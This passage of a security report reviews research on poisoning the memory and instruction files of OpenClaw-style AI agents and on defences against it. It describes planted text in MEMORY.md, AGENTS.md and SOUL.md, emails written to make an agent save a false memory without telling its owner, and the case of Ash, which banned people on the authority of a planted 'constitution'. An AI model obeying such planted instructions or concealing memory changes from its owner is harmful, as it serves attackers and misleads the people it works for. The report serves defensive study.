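| Part poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

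These rates are fairly conservative in one respect, because the researchers counted an agent as safe if it asked for confirmation or more information before acting, even if a careless owner would have said yes. To confirm that an attack had succeeded, they checked for outside evidence, such as an email that had arrived or a refund that Stripe had recorded.

In half of the cases behind the Knowledge figure, the researchers put the false information into the current conversation instead of a memory file, and sent the harmful request in the same session. The published breakdown implies a success rate of about 79% for MEMORY.md alone, so the combined figure slightly understates how often poisoning a memory file works.

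Poisoning made all four models much more dangerous, and the researchers conclude that the vulnerability is structural and not specific to any model. But an owner's choice of model still makes a large difference, since with poisoned Knowledge, Opus 4.6 took the harmful action about half as often as Sonnet 4.5.

A later test gives somewhat lower figures for some of the same models. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes software that uses a language model to write attack cases, along with the files and web pages needed to run them. Its benchmark contains 330 of these cases. In 150 of them, the planted text is already in the agent's files or skills, and the test is whether the agent does what the attacker wants during an ordinary task. On OpenClaw, it did so in 45% of cases with GPT-5.4, 69% with Sonnet 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

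The choice of file also affected the result. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, text in AGENTS.md, the agent's operating manual, led to the harmful action 78% of the time, compared with 62% across all five places the researchers tested. An agent may give more weight to this file than to its other notes. SOUL.md, the personality file, was the easiest of the text files to poison. An owner who checks only MEMORY.md would miss instructions planted in either file.

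### Getting text into memory from outside

An attacker also has to get the text into those files. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, the agents accepted 87.5–100% of the Knowledge injections, depending on the model, and 65–96% of the Identity injections.

Li and colleagues object that the requests to change the files came through the user's own chat, where an attacker would not normally be. An agent has little reason to refuse when its owner seems to be asking it to remember something. This is a good objection for a private assistant, but it is weaker for an agent like Ash, which took messages from many people and once mistook a tester for its owner.

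In their own benchmark, Li and colleagues let the attacker use only material the agent would come across during its work, such as a web page or a document. OpenClaw agents still saved the planted text or installed the planted skill in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. For MEMORY.md alone, the range was 53% to 73%. The same four models saved planted material in an average of 66% of cases when run on OpenClaw and 13% when run on SeClaw, a framework designed for security.

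In July 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) introduced MEMGHOST, a language model trained to write emails that plant a false fact or preference in an agent's memory. The attacker could send only one email and received no replies from the agent. During training, the team tested emails on an imitation of an OpenClaw-style agent and rewarded the model when an email changed the agent's memory without the agent mentioning it to the user.

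For the test, the researchers put one malicious email among harmless ones in a working mailbox. The agent read it either when the user asked about the inbox or during a scheduled check. In a separate session, the user then made an ordinary request to which the false memory was relevant. The attack succeeded only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal the attempt in its visible reply, and later behaved differently because of that memory. The table shows how often the agent saved the false memory and how often the whole attack succeeded.

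| Model | Scheduled check: saved | Scheduled check: whole attack | User's request: saved | User's request: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 88% | 95% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 71% | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 80% | 93% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% | 91% | 89% | 77% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96% | 75% | 96% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95% | 79% | 98% | 21% |

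The result for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw during scheduled checks, 87.5% before rounding, represents 49 successes in 56 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94%. The two Claude models ran on Anthropic's Claude Code software kit instead of OpenClaw, so their results don't isolate the effect of the model.

An agent's memory can be poisoned even when the success rate for the whole attack is low. When users asked about their inboxes, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory almost every time, but the attack usually failed because the model also showed the user its reasoning, which gave the attempt away. A user who skimmed the reply would still have had a poisoned agent. Scheduled checks make the attack harder to notice, because an agent that finds nothing urgent may not message the user.

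This test partly answers the complaint that Ash was vulnerable only because the researchers had put it in a hostile group chat, because someone who can only send one email can also change what a private assistant remembers. The attack also worked on two other agent frameworks, NanoClaw and Hermes, with success rates of 80% and 82% during scheduled checks. When Mem0, a separate database that the agent searches by meaning, replaced OpenClaw's memory files, the rate was 86%.

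However, the emails planted fixed statements rather than links. None of the tests with measured success rates, including this one, involved a saved link to a page that later changed, so there is still no success rate for Taglicht's method.

Zhang and colleagues also tried five kinds of manually written email that openly told the agent to save something and keep quiet about it. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 never saved the text from these emails, but they saved the false memory 52–96% of the time when MEMGHOST had written the email. This fits the earlier suggestion that models learn to recognize familiar attacks.

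### Cases selected because they worked

The July and October rates both come from cases the researchers had filtered. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into an OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.4, and kept a case only if the agent then behaved as the attacker wanted. That left 108 cases, 52 for training and 56 for the final test.

The filter makes sense for testing delivery by email, because an email cannot do harm by planting a memory that has no effect. But it raises the final success rate, especially for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, which the team used to filter the cases. If all the discarded cases had failed in the full test, a success rate of 87.5% on the remaining cases would be about 47% of the original set.

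Li and colleagues filtered even more heavily. They kept a case only if it passed several quality checks and then succeeded against a trial agent, which by default ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. After they had generated 1,500 cases, about 20% of those that tried to plant text had passed, as had 46% of those that started with the text already planted. Some of the rest were faulty, for example because the agent had no reason to open the page containing the attack.

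As one would expect, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most vulnerable model on OpenClaw in the finished benchmark. Excluding it lowers the average rate for planting text from 66% to 60%. Yet even it saved the planted material in only 81% of the cases selected this way, which suggests that the same attack on the same agent can work once and fail the next time.

Researchers have good reason to select difficult cases, because a benchmark of attacks that never work would not show any difference between agents. Li and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time on two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In the new benchmark, the same two models saved planted material on OpenClaw in more than 60% of cases. The chance that a given owner's agent will be poisoned this year also depends on how many people try, how good their attacks are, and what the agent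 reads, so neither figure measures it.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* has a different bias. People experienced in attacking OpenClaw wrote all of its cases by hand, so its rates reflect attackers who know the software well. Comparing its clean and poisoned agents is more informative than looking at any single rate, because both faced the same twelve kinds of harm.

### Thousands of emails and no leaked secret

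The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a public contest. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email an OpenClaw assistant named Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a secrets file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but Fiu never revealed the secret. The senders posed as administrators, invented emergencies and compliance audits, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes.

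Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as Doug and Mira in the February study. Its protection was a few lines of instructions not to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out in response to anything in an email. Irarrázaval saw the model repeatedly refer to these lines in its reasoning, and became less worried about prompt injection.

The contest is good evidence that a strong model with clear instructions can resist many one-off attempts to extract a secret. If the emails had been 6,000 independent attempts of equal quality, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but many people tried similar tricks, so the attempts were not independent. At first Fiu also read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval later had Fiu read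 each email in a fresh context.

But the contest did not test memory poisoning. To win, someone had to get the secret out of Fiu, despite its instructions not to reply to emails. An email that only persuaded Fiu to remember a false fact would have counted as a failure. A memory attack can succeed without any reply, and in the MEMGHOST test the agent's silence helped the attacker. The contest also had no later session in which the owner made an ordinary request that a planted memory could affect.

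Irarrázaval does not report checking Fiu's memory for planted text, but the emails influenced what Fiu saved at least once. After about 500 of them, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. The note was correct and probably made Fiu more careful, but it shows that strangers' emails could lead to a memory entry despite the instruction about files.

Attackers in the contest also had almost nothing to learn from because Fiu stayed silent, whereas Taglicht could learn from Ash's refusals. Irarrázaval, who considers a conversation of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts, would have liked Fiu to answer every email, but that would have cost too much.

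Opus 4.6 did less well when the attacker wrote to it as its user. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, it accepted 75% of the false entries for MEMORY.md that researchers sent this way through the chat channel. Once such an entry was in place, it carried out the harmful request 80% of the time. These results don't contradict the contest's, because the contestants wrote as strangers. Zhang and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6, so it is unclear how well it would resist emails from a model trained to poison memories.

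### Text saved, recalled and acted on

Planted text can do harm only if the agent saves it, recalls it in a later session, and acts on it. The tests measure different parts of this sequence.

| Test | Text saved | Later effect | What counts as the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, all six combinations | 98.2% | 76.8% | The reply contains the planted reasoning |
| *Your Agent, Their Asset*, MEMORY.md only | 75–100% | 80–100%, with the text already in place | The agent does something harmful without asking first |
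| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, scheduled checks | 96.4% | 87.5% | A judging model finds that the false memory affected the agent's behavior |
| Li and colleagues, average of four models on OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2%, with the text already in place | Files or app records show the attacker's intended result |

The effects in the last column vary in seriousness. Sending a passport scan to a stranger does damage immediately. A shopping agent that follows planted reasoning may pick the wrong product, which the customer can still return. In the MEMGHOST test, an agent could count as affected for giving bad advice that the user might not have followed.

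Multiplying a saving rate by an acting rate does not reliably predict how often the whole attack works. For Opus 4.6 and MEMORY.md, *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports rates of 75% for saving and 80% for acting, which would give 60%. The actual rate over both steps was about 48%, according to the published breakdown. One possible reason is that the researchers measured the acting rate with text they had put in the file themselves. An agent that writes the entry may shorten it or express doubt about it, and either could weaken the effect.

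Multiplying the two rates from Li and colleagues makes even less sense, because they come from separate sets of cases. Their benchmark does not measure how often a single attack gets through both stages.

None of the four tests reports recall as a separate rate. This matters most for text that OpenClaw does not load automatically, such as a daily log or a linked page. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this when they trained MEMGHOST by giving an email only a fifth of the usual reward for saving text if it was saved where the agent would have to search for it. They chose that fraction rather than measuring how often agents find such text. Recall is also the least documented step of the constitution attack.

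The tests also cover short periods, and most check a single later request, often in the next session. Li and colleagues suggest future work on how poisoned files change over many sessions. An agent that keeps editing its memory might drop a planted entry after a week, or might copy it into other files, making it harder to remove.

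## What stops planted instructions, and at what cost?

An owner can stop a planted instruction at four points: when an outsider talks to the agent, when the agent writes to memory, when the software loads that memory, and when the agent acts on it. The most reliable defenses against the constitution would have been to let only Chris talk to Ash, or to require Chris's approval before Ash removed people or emailed other agents. Either would have made Ash less useful as a shared assistant.

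The tests of defenses did not include a saved link to a page that later changed, so the middle column of this table is a judgment based on how the attack worked.

| Defense | Would it have stopped the constitution attack? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept messages only from the owner | Yes, in the form Taglicht used | Colleagues cannot use the agent |
| Check fixed user IDs | No, because the attack did not depend on posing as Chris | Very little |
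| Make instruction files read-only | Probably not, because the link was in a memory file | The owner edits those files by hand |
| Require approval for memory writes | Only if Chris had questioned a harmless-looking link | One decision for each saved item |
| Save a fixed copy of a linked document | Yes, for everything Taglicht added later | The copy goes out of date |
| Keep untrusted memory out of automatic loading | Probably not, because a reminder could send Ash looking for the link | The agent loses useful memories too |
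| Require approval for consequential actions | Yes, if Chris had rejected the bans and emails | Frequent interruptions |

Combining several defenses is safer than relying on one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defenses against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collects 543 fixes that users suggested in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security, and argues for layers of defense.

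### Who may talk to the agent

OpenClaw advises running one gateway per owner, or per group of people who trust each other. If several people can message an agent that has tools, each can steer everything the agent can do. Separate sessions keep their conversations private but do not limit what the agent will do for each person.

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the current defaults. In most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent privately gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. In group chats, the agent works only in groups on an approved list and usually responds only when someone mentions it. If Chris had been the only approved person, Taglicht could not have proposed the constitution in chat or sent the reminders.

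But Ash was supposed to help any researcher who asked. A team that wants a shared agent can give it few tools and keep a more powerful one private, which is close to what OpenClaw recommends for workplaces. Even a private agent reads emails and web pages, so planted instructions can still reach it through those.

Checking fixed user IDs takes little effort and would have helped against the tester who renamed his account "Chris." OpenClaw's settings for Discord, Slack and several other apps label matching people by name as dangerous. The check works best in ordinary code, which can reserve certain commands for the owner's ID even if the model misidentifies the speaker. It would not have affected Taglicht, a non-owner whose proposal Ash accepted.

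### What may be written to memory

In the early version of OpenClaw that McCauley and colleagues attacked, the model alone decided whether to write to a file. Its instructions discouraged it from touching files outside the workspace, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

OpenClaw now lists AGENTS.md and the other instruction files as written only by humans, but this is a design rule, and an agent can still edit workspace files if its tools allow it. To block edits reliably, an owner has to remove the agent's write access to the instruction files, including access through the shell. File permissions alone would not have stopped agents with administrator rights, which Shapira and colleagues gave to some of theirs. The drawback of read-only files is that an agent can no longer save a request for shorter emails in its own manual. Read-only instruction files would have protected Ash's name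 and operating rules from the impersonator, but they would not have blocked a link in a memory file.

Settings need the same protection. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let a model under an attacker's influence save unsafe OpenClaw settings that could survive a restart, including ones for memory and command execution. OpenClaw had kept a list of settings the model could not change, but the list missed some new settings. Since version 2026.4.23, the model can change only settings on an approved list.

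Another option is for the agent to ask the owner before each write. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested this by adding a paragraph to AGENTS.md. It told the agent to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval, with special attention to web and email addresses. The researchers then sent matched sets of malicious and legitimate requests to update memory and identity files.

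| Share of requests that changed the file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, no protection | 92.6% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 68.4% |
| Malicious, with protection | 16.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Legitimate, no protection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate, with protection | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.0% |

On average, protection cut the share of malicious updates that succeeded from 87% to 5%, and of legitimate ones from 100% to about 6%. The researchers conclude that protection effectively stops the agent from learning, because the models could not tell malicious updates from legitimate ones.

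That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The paragraph told agents to wait for approval, and the researchers do not describe anyone giving it. If nobody did, many of the legitimate updates were only delayed, and an owner could have approved them by sending one more message. By the same reasoning, the 5% figure is optimistic, since a careless owner might approve some malicious proposals.

Chris might well have approved the link, since the constitution contained nothing harmful yet. To catch the problem, he would have had to ask who could edit the page.

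Software that screens text does worse. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening step rejected none of 360 false memories. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) found that a keyword filter gave the same results as no defense on all six models tested, because the model's own notes persisted, not the original text. Screening is also difficult because a false payment address looks like a real one. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking entries one at a time can catch openly harmful text but misses entries that do harm only in combination or after a later trigger.

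The simplest protection for links is to save the document instead of its address. If Ash had stored the agreed text of the constitution, the holidays and bans that Taglicht added later would have had no effect until Ash saved a new copy, and Chris could have compared that copy with the old one. An agent can also save the link and a digital fingerprint of the approved text, and stop if the page no longer matches. Both methods fail if the first version is already harmful, and are inconvenient for pages that are supposed to change, such as a schedule or price list.

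### What is loaded later

OpenClaw's largest change since February concerns what it loads automatically. The release notes for an August version, *v2026.8.1*, describe a memory system that records where new material came from. It sorts entries by source into four classes: the owner, the agent's work for the owner, untrusted sources, and the system. Messages from non-owners in group chats count as untrusted. OpenClaw keeps the labels in a database outside the text, so writing in a note that it came from the owner does not make the note trusted.

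A background process called dreaming now moves notes into MEMORY.md, and it skips untrusted ones. The agent can also write to the file directly. If it writes to it while answering a non-owner, or after reading web content in the same turn, OpenClaw marks the whole file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*. The agent can still find the file's contents by searching.

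This would probably have marked Ash's memory file as untrusted when Ash saved the link, if the link was in MEMORY.md. But the attack may not have needed automatic loading, since Taglicht's reminder could have prompted Ash to search. In the current version, the search result would carry a warning that it is untrusted, which might have led Ash to refuse more often.

The protection has a serious drawback because it applies to the whole file. One line saved at a stranger's request can stop all of an owner's long-term memory from loading automatically. A vandal could do this deliberately, without getting the agent to follow any instruction.

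It also has gaps:

- The trust record covers MEMORY.md and USER.md, but McCauley and colleagues planted their instructions in HEARTBEAT.md.
- OpenClaw does not record edits made through the shell. It notices the mismatch only at the next write that it does track.
- A tool has to declare that its results came from the network. If it doesn't, text the agent writes from those results can pass as its own work.
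- Memory files from before the update keep their old classification.

The third gap was wider in July, when OpenClaw trusted anything the agent wrote during an owner's turn, even if it came from a web page. OpenClaw's *Provenance* acknowledges that the new system has not been proven immune to every poisoning attack.

The hardest part of tracking sources is that agents rewrite what they read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarizes a web page in its own words, which makes the summary look like one of the agent's own harmless memories. The paper proposes that the software record the summary's true origin and keep that record through every rewrite. According to Motwani, no attacks succeeded against this design in its developers' tests on eight models.

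Other uses of source records have interfered more with agents' legitimate work. Motwani reports that when Cerruti and colleagues filtered memories by source, legitimate actions fell from 93% to 53%. *Utility Under Attack* tested ranking untrusted memories lower in search results and found no usable setting. An untrusted memory could not appear in the results if a moderately similar trusted one was available, even when the user needed the untrusted one.

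### What the agent may do with it

Source labels protect more reliably when software enforces them as the agent acts. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that, just before a command runs, software should check where each detail in it came from. An agent could then remember a supplier's new account number but couldn't pay into that account without this check.

Motwani measured how much enforcement adds. Six models worked as a simulated office assistant for 60 sessions, and each faced 150 planted items, such as a false bank account or a standing instruction to copy material to an outsider. One version of the assistant had no defense. In a second, the model saw a label on each memory but could ignore it. In a third, the software also stopped untrusted memories from starting an action and asked the user to confirm untrusted details. The simulated user wrongly approved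 one planted detail in ten.

| Model | Attacks that worked: no defense | Labels | Enforced | Requests completed without asking the user: no defense | Labels | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
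| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns come from runs without an attacker. Every model reached 86% under enforcement because 15 of the 105 relevant requests led to a question for the user, one for each legitimate outside fact in the test. The question came the first time the fact mattered, and the software then stored the answer as the user's own. An agent that relies on many outside facts would ask more often.

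For most of the models, labels alone caused more interruptions than enforcement did. When the software cleaned up its memory, it merged the user's answers with untrusted entries on the same topic. The merged entries kept the untrusted label, so careful models asked the user again. Keeping the two kinds of entries separate fixed this.

These results are encouraging but come from an easy test. The planted texts were fixed templates that did not adapt to the defense, and the simulated user always knew the right answer when asked. When the simulated user instead approved half of the planted details, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

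This kind of enforcement would probably have stopped Ash from banning people on the constitution's authority if the software had treated both the document and Taglicht's messages as outside material. Chris would have received the request instead.

Written advice to the agent is weaker. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested three kinds on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the easiest model to attack in that study. The third was GuardianClaw, a checklist for tracing each serious action to a clear instruction from the agent's owner. The table shows how often the agent still took the harmful action.

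| Defense | No poisoning | Poisoned memory | Poisoned identity files | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| GuardianClaw, loaded every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

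The checklist helped a lot when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session, but the agent did not open it on its own. The checklist helped much less against poisoned skills, whose programs the agent ran without reading. The researchers did not report how often it interrupted legitimate work.

Taking tools away from an agent is more dependable than advising it. Ash could not have removed members from the server if it had lacked permission, whatever the wording of the constitution. OpenClaw recommends running risky tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and denying scheduling and settings tools to any agent that handles untrusted content. By default, though, OpenClaw lets the agent run shell commands without approval, which it describes as intentional for a single trusted owner.

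It also suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass on a summary. This limits the damage that agent can do, but its summary can still include the planted instruction, as Tenable's attack on ChatGPT's memory showed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for deciding which abilities to remove. Within one session, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

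- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Ash had all three. To follow the rule, Chris would have had to close the agent to outsiders, remove its access to email and server administration, or supervise what it did.

Memory creates a loophole because the rule applies to one session at a time. On Monday, an agent with no access to private data could read a stranger's page and save a line from it. On Wednesday, it could use private data and send emails without reading anything new from outside. Each session would appear to follow the rule. To close the loophole, an owner has to treat saved text from outsiders as untrusted input every time the agent reads it.

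All of these approvals depend on someone reading the requests. Motwani cites field studies in which people often clicked through browser security warnings, and an argument by Mitchell and colleagues that people check agents' requests less carefully when they get them repeatedly. Asking only about consequential actions, such as payments, bans and messages to new recipients, reduces the number of requests.

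### Notes about blocked attacks

In August 2026 a security vendor reported that even when an agent blocks an attack, its notes about the attack can enter its memory, and the agent may later trust them. For example, an agent might refuse an instruction and then log the incident, repeating the attacker's address or claims. In a later session, the log would look like the agent's own record.

The vendor has a commercial interest in such findings, and the independent evidence is indirect. According to Motwani, Xiao found that planted warnings can make agents withhold legitimate actions, and that telling agents to be cautious makes this worse. So text about safety can be used to manipulate an agent, but Xiao's result does not show that agents treat their own incident notes as trusted instructions.

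Motwani's labeling rule would cover incident notes that contain the attacker's text, because it marks as untrusted everything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session. OpenClaw's protection is narrower because its marking for web content ends with the user's next message, so a note the owner requests one message later might escape it. A safer incident note would record the date, source and decision, and leave the attacker's text in a separate log that the agent does not load.

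### Finding and removing a planted instruction

An owner who suspects a planted instruction should first pause the agent's scheduled tasks and close its open sessions, which may still contain the instruction. Copies of the files and session logs are worth saving before anything is deleted, because they show what the agent read and did.

OpenClaw's diagnostic command, "openclaw doctor," lists memory files that OpenClaw has stopped loading, with the time and session of each file's last recorded write. That write may be later than the one that caused the problem. A clean result doesn't show that AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md or installed skills are safe. The owner has to read those, along with the scheduled tasks and settings, and preferably compare them with copies from before the suspected attack.

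To find an instruction behind a link, the owner can search the files for web addresses and check who can edit each page. Opening the pages in an ordinary browser is better than having the agent read them again. The session logs are better evidence than the current text, which may have changed. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a gist, so Chris could have compared the dates of the constitution's changes with the dates of the bans, unless Taglicht had deleted the gist.

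The owner then has to delete every copy of the address and any summaries of the page, and check other agents that received the link, in this case Jarvis. Blocking the address on the network protects against copies the owner missed.

OpenClaw's "memory forget" command, added in August, can remove memories that came from a chosen session, person or type of source. The owner should ask for a preview first, because the command otherwise deletes without confirmation. It also stops the selected sessions from feeding back into memory. But it finds memories by their recorded origins, and OpenClaw warns that direct edits by the agent may have none. If Ash had written the link directly into its memory file, the command might have listed the file for review without deleting the line. The command also leaves original transcripts, paraphrases and other agents' memories in place.

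Clean-up removes far more planted items when agents keep source records. When Motwani tried to remove everything that came from the malicious documents, 67–93% of the saved planted items remained in agents without these records, and none remained in agents with them. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories the clean-up also deleted, but an earlier benchmark, MemSecBench, found that repairs often delete harmless memories.

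A memory file stays marked as untrusted in OpenClaw even after someone deletes the planted line. Neither the agent's later edits nor the owner's changes in a text editor clear the mark, so if the owner only deletes the line, the agent still won't load the file automatically.
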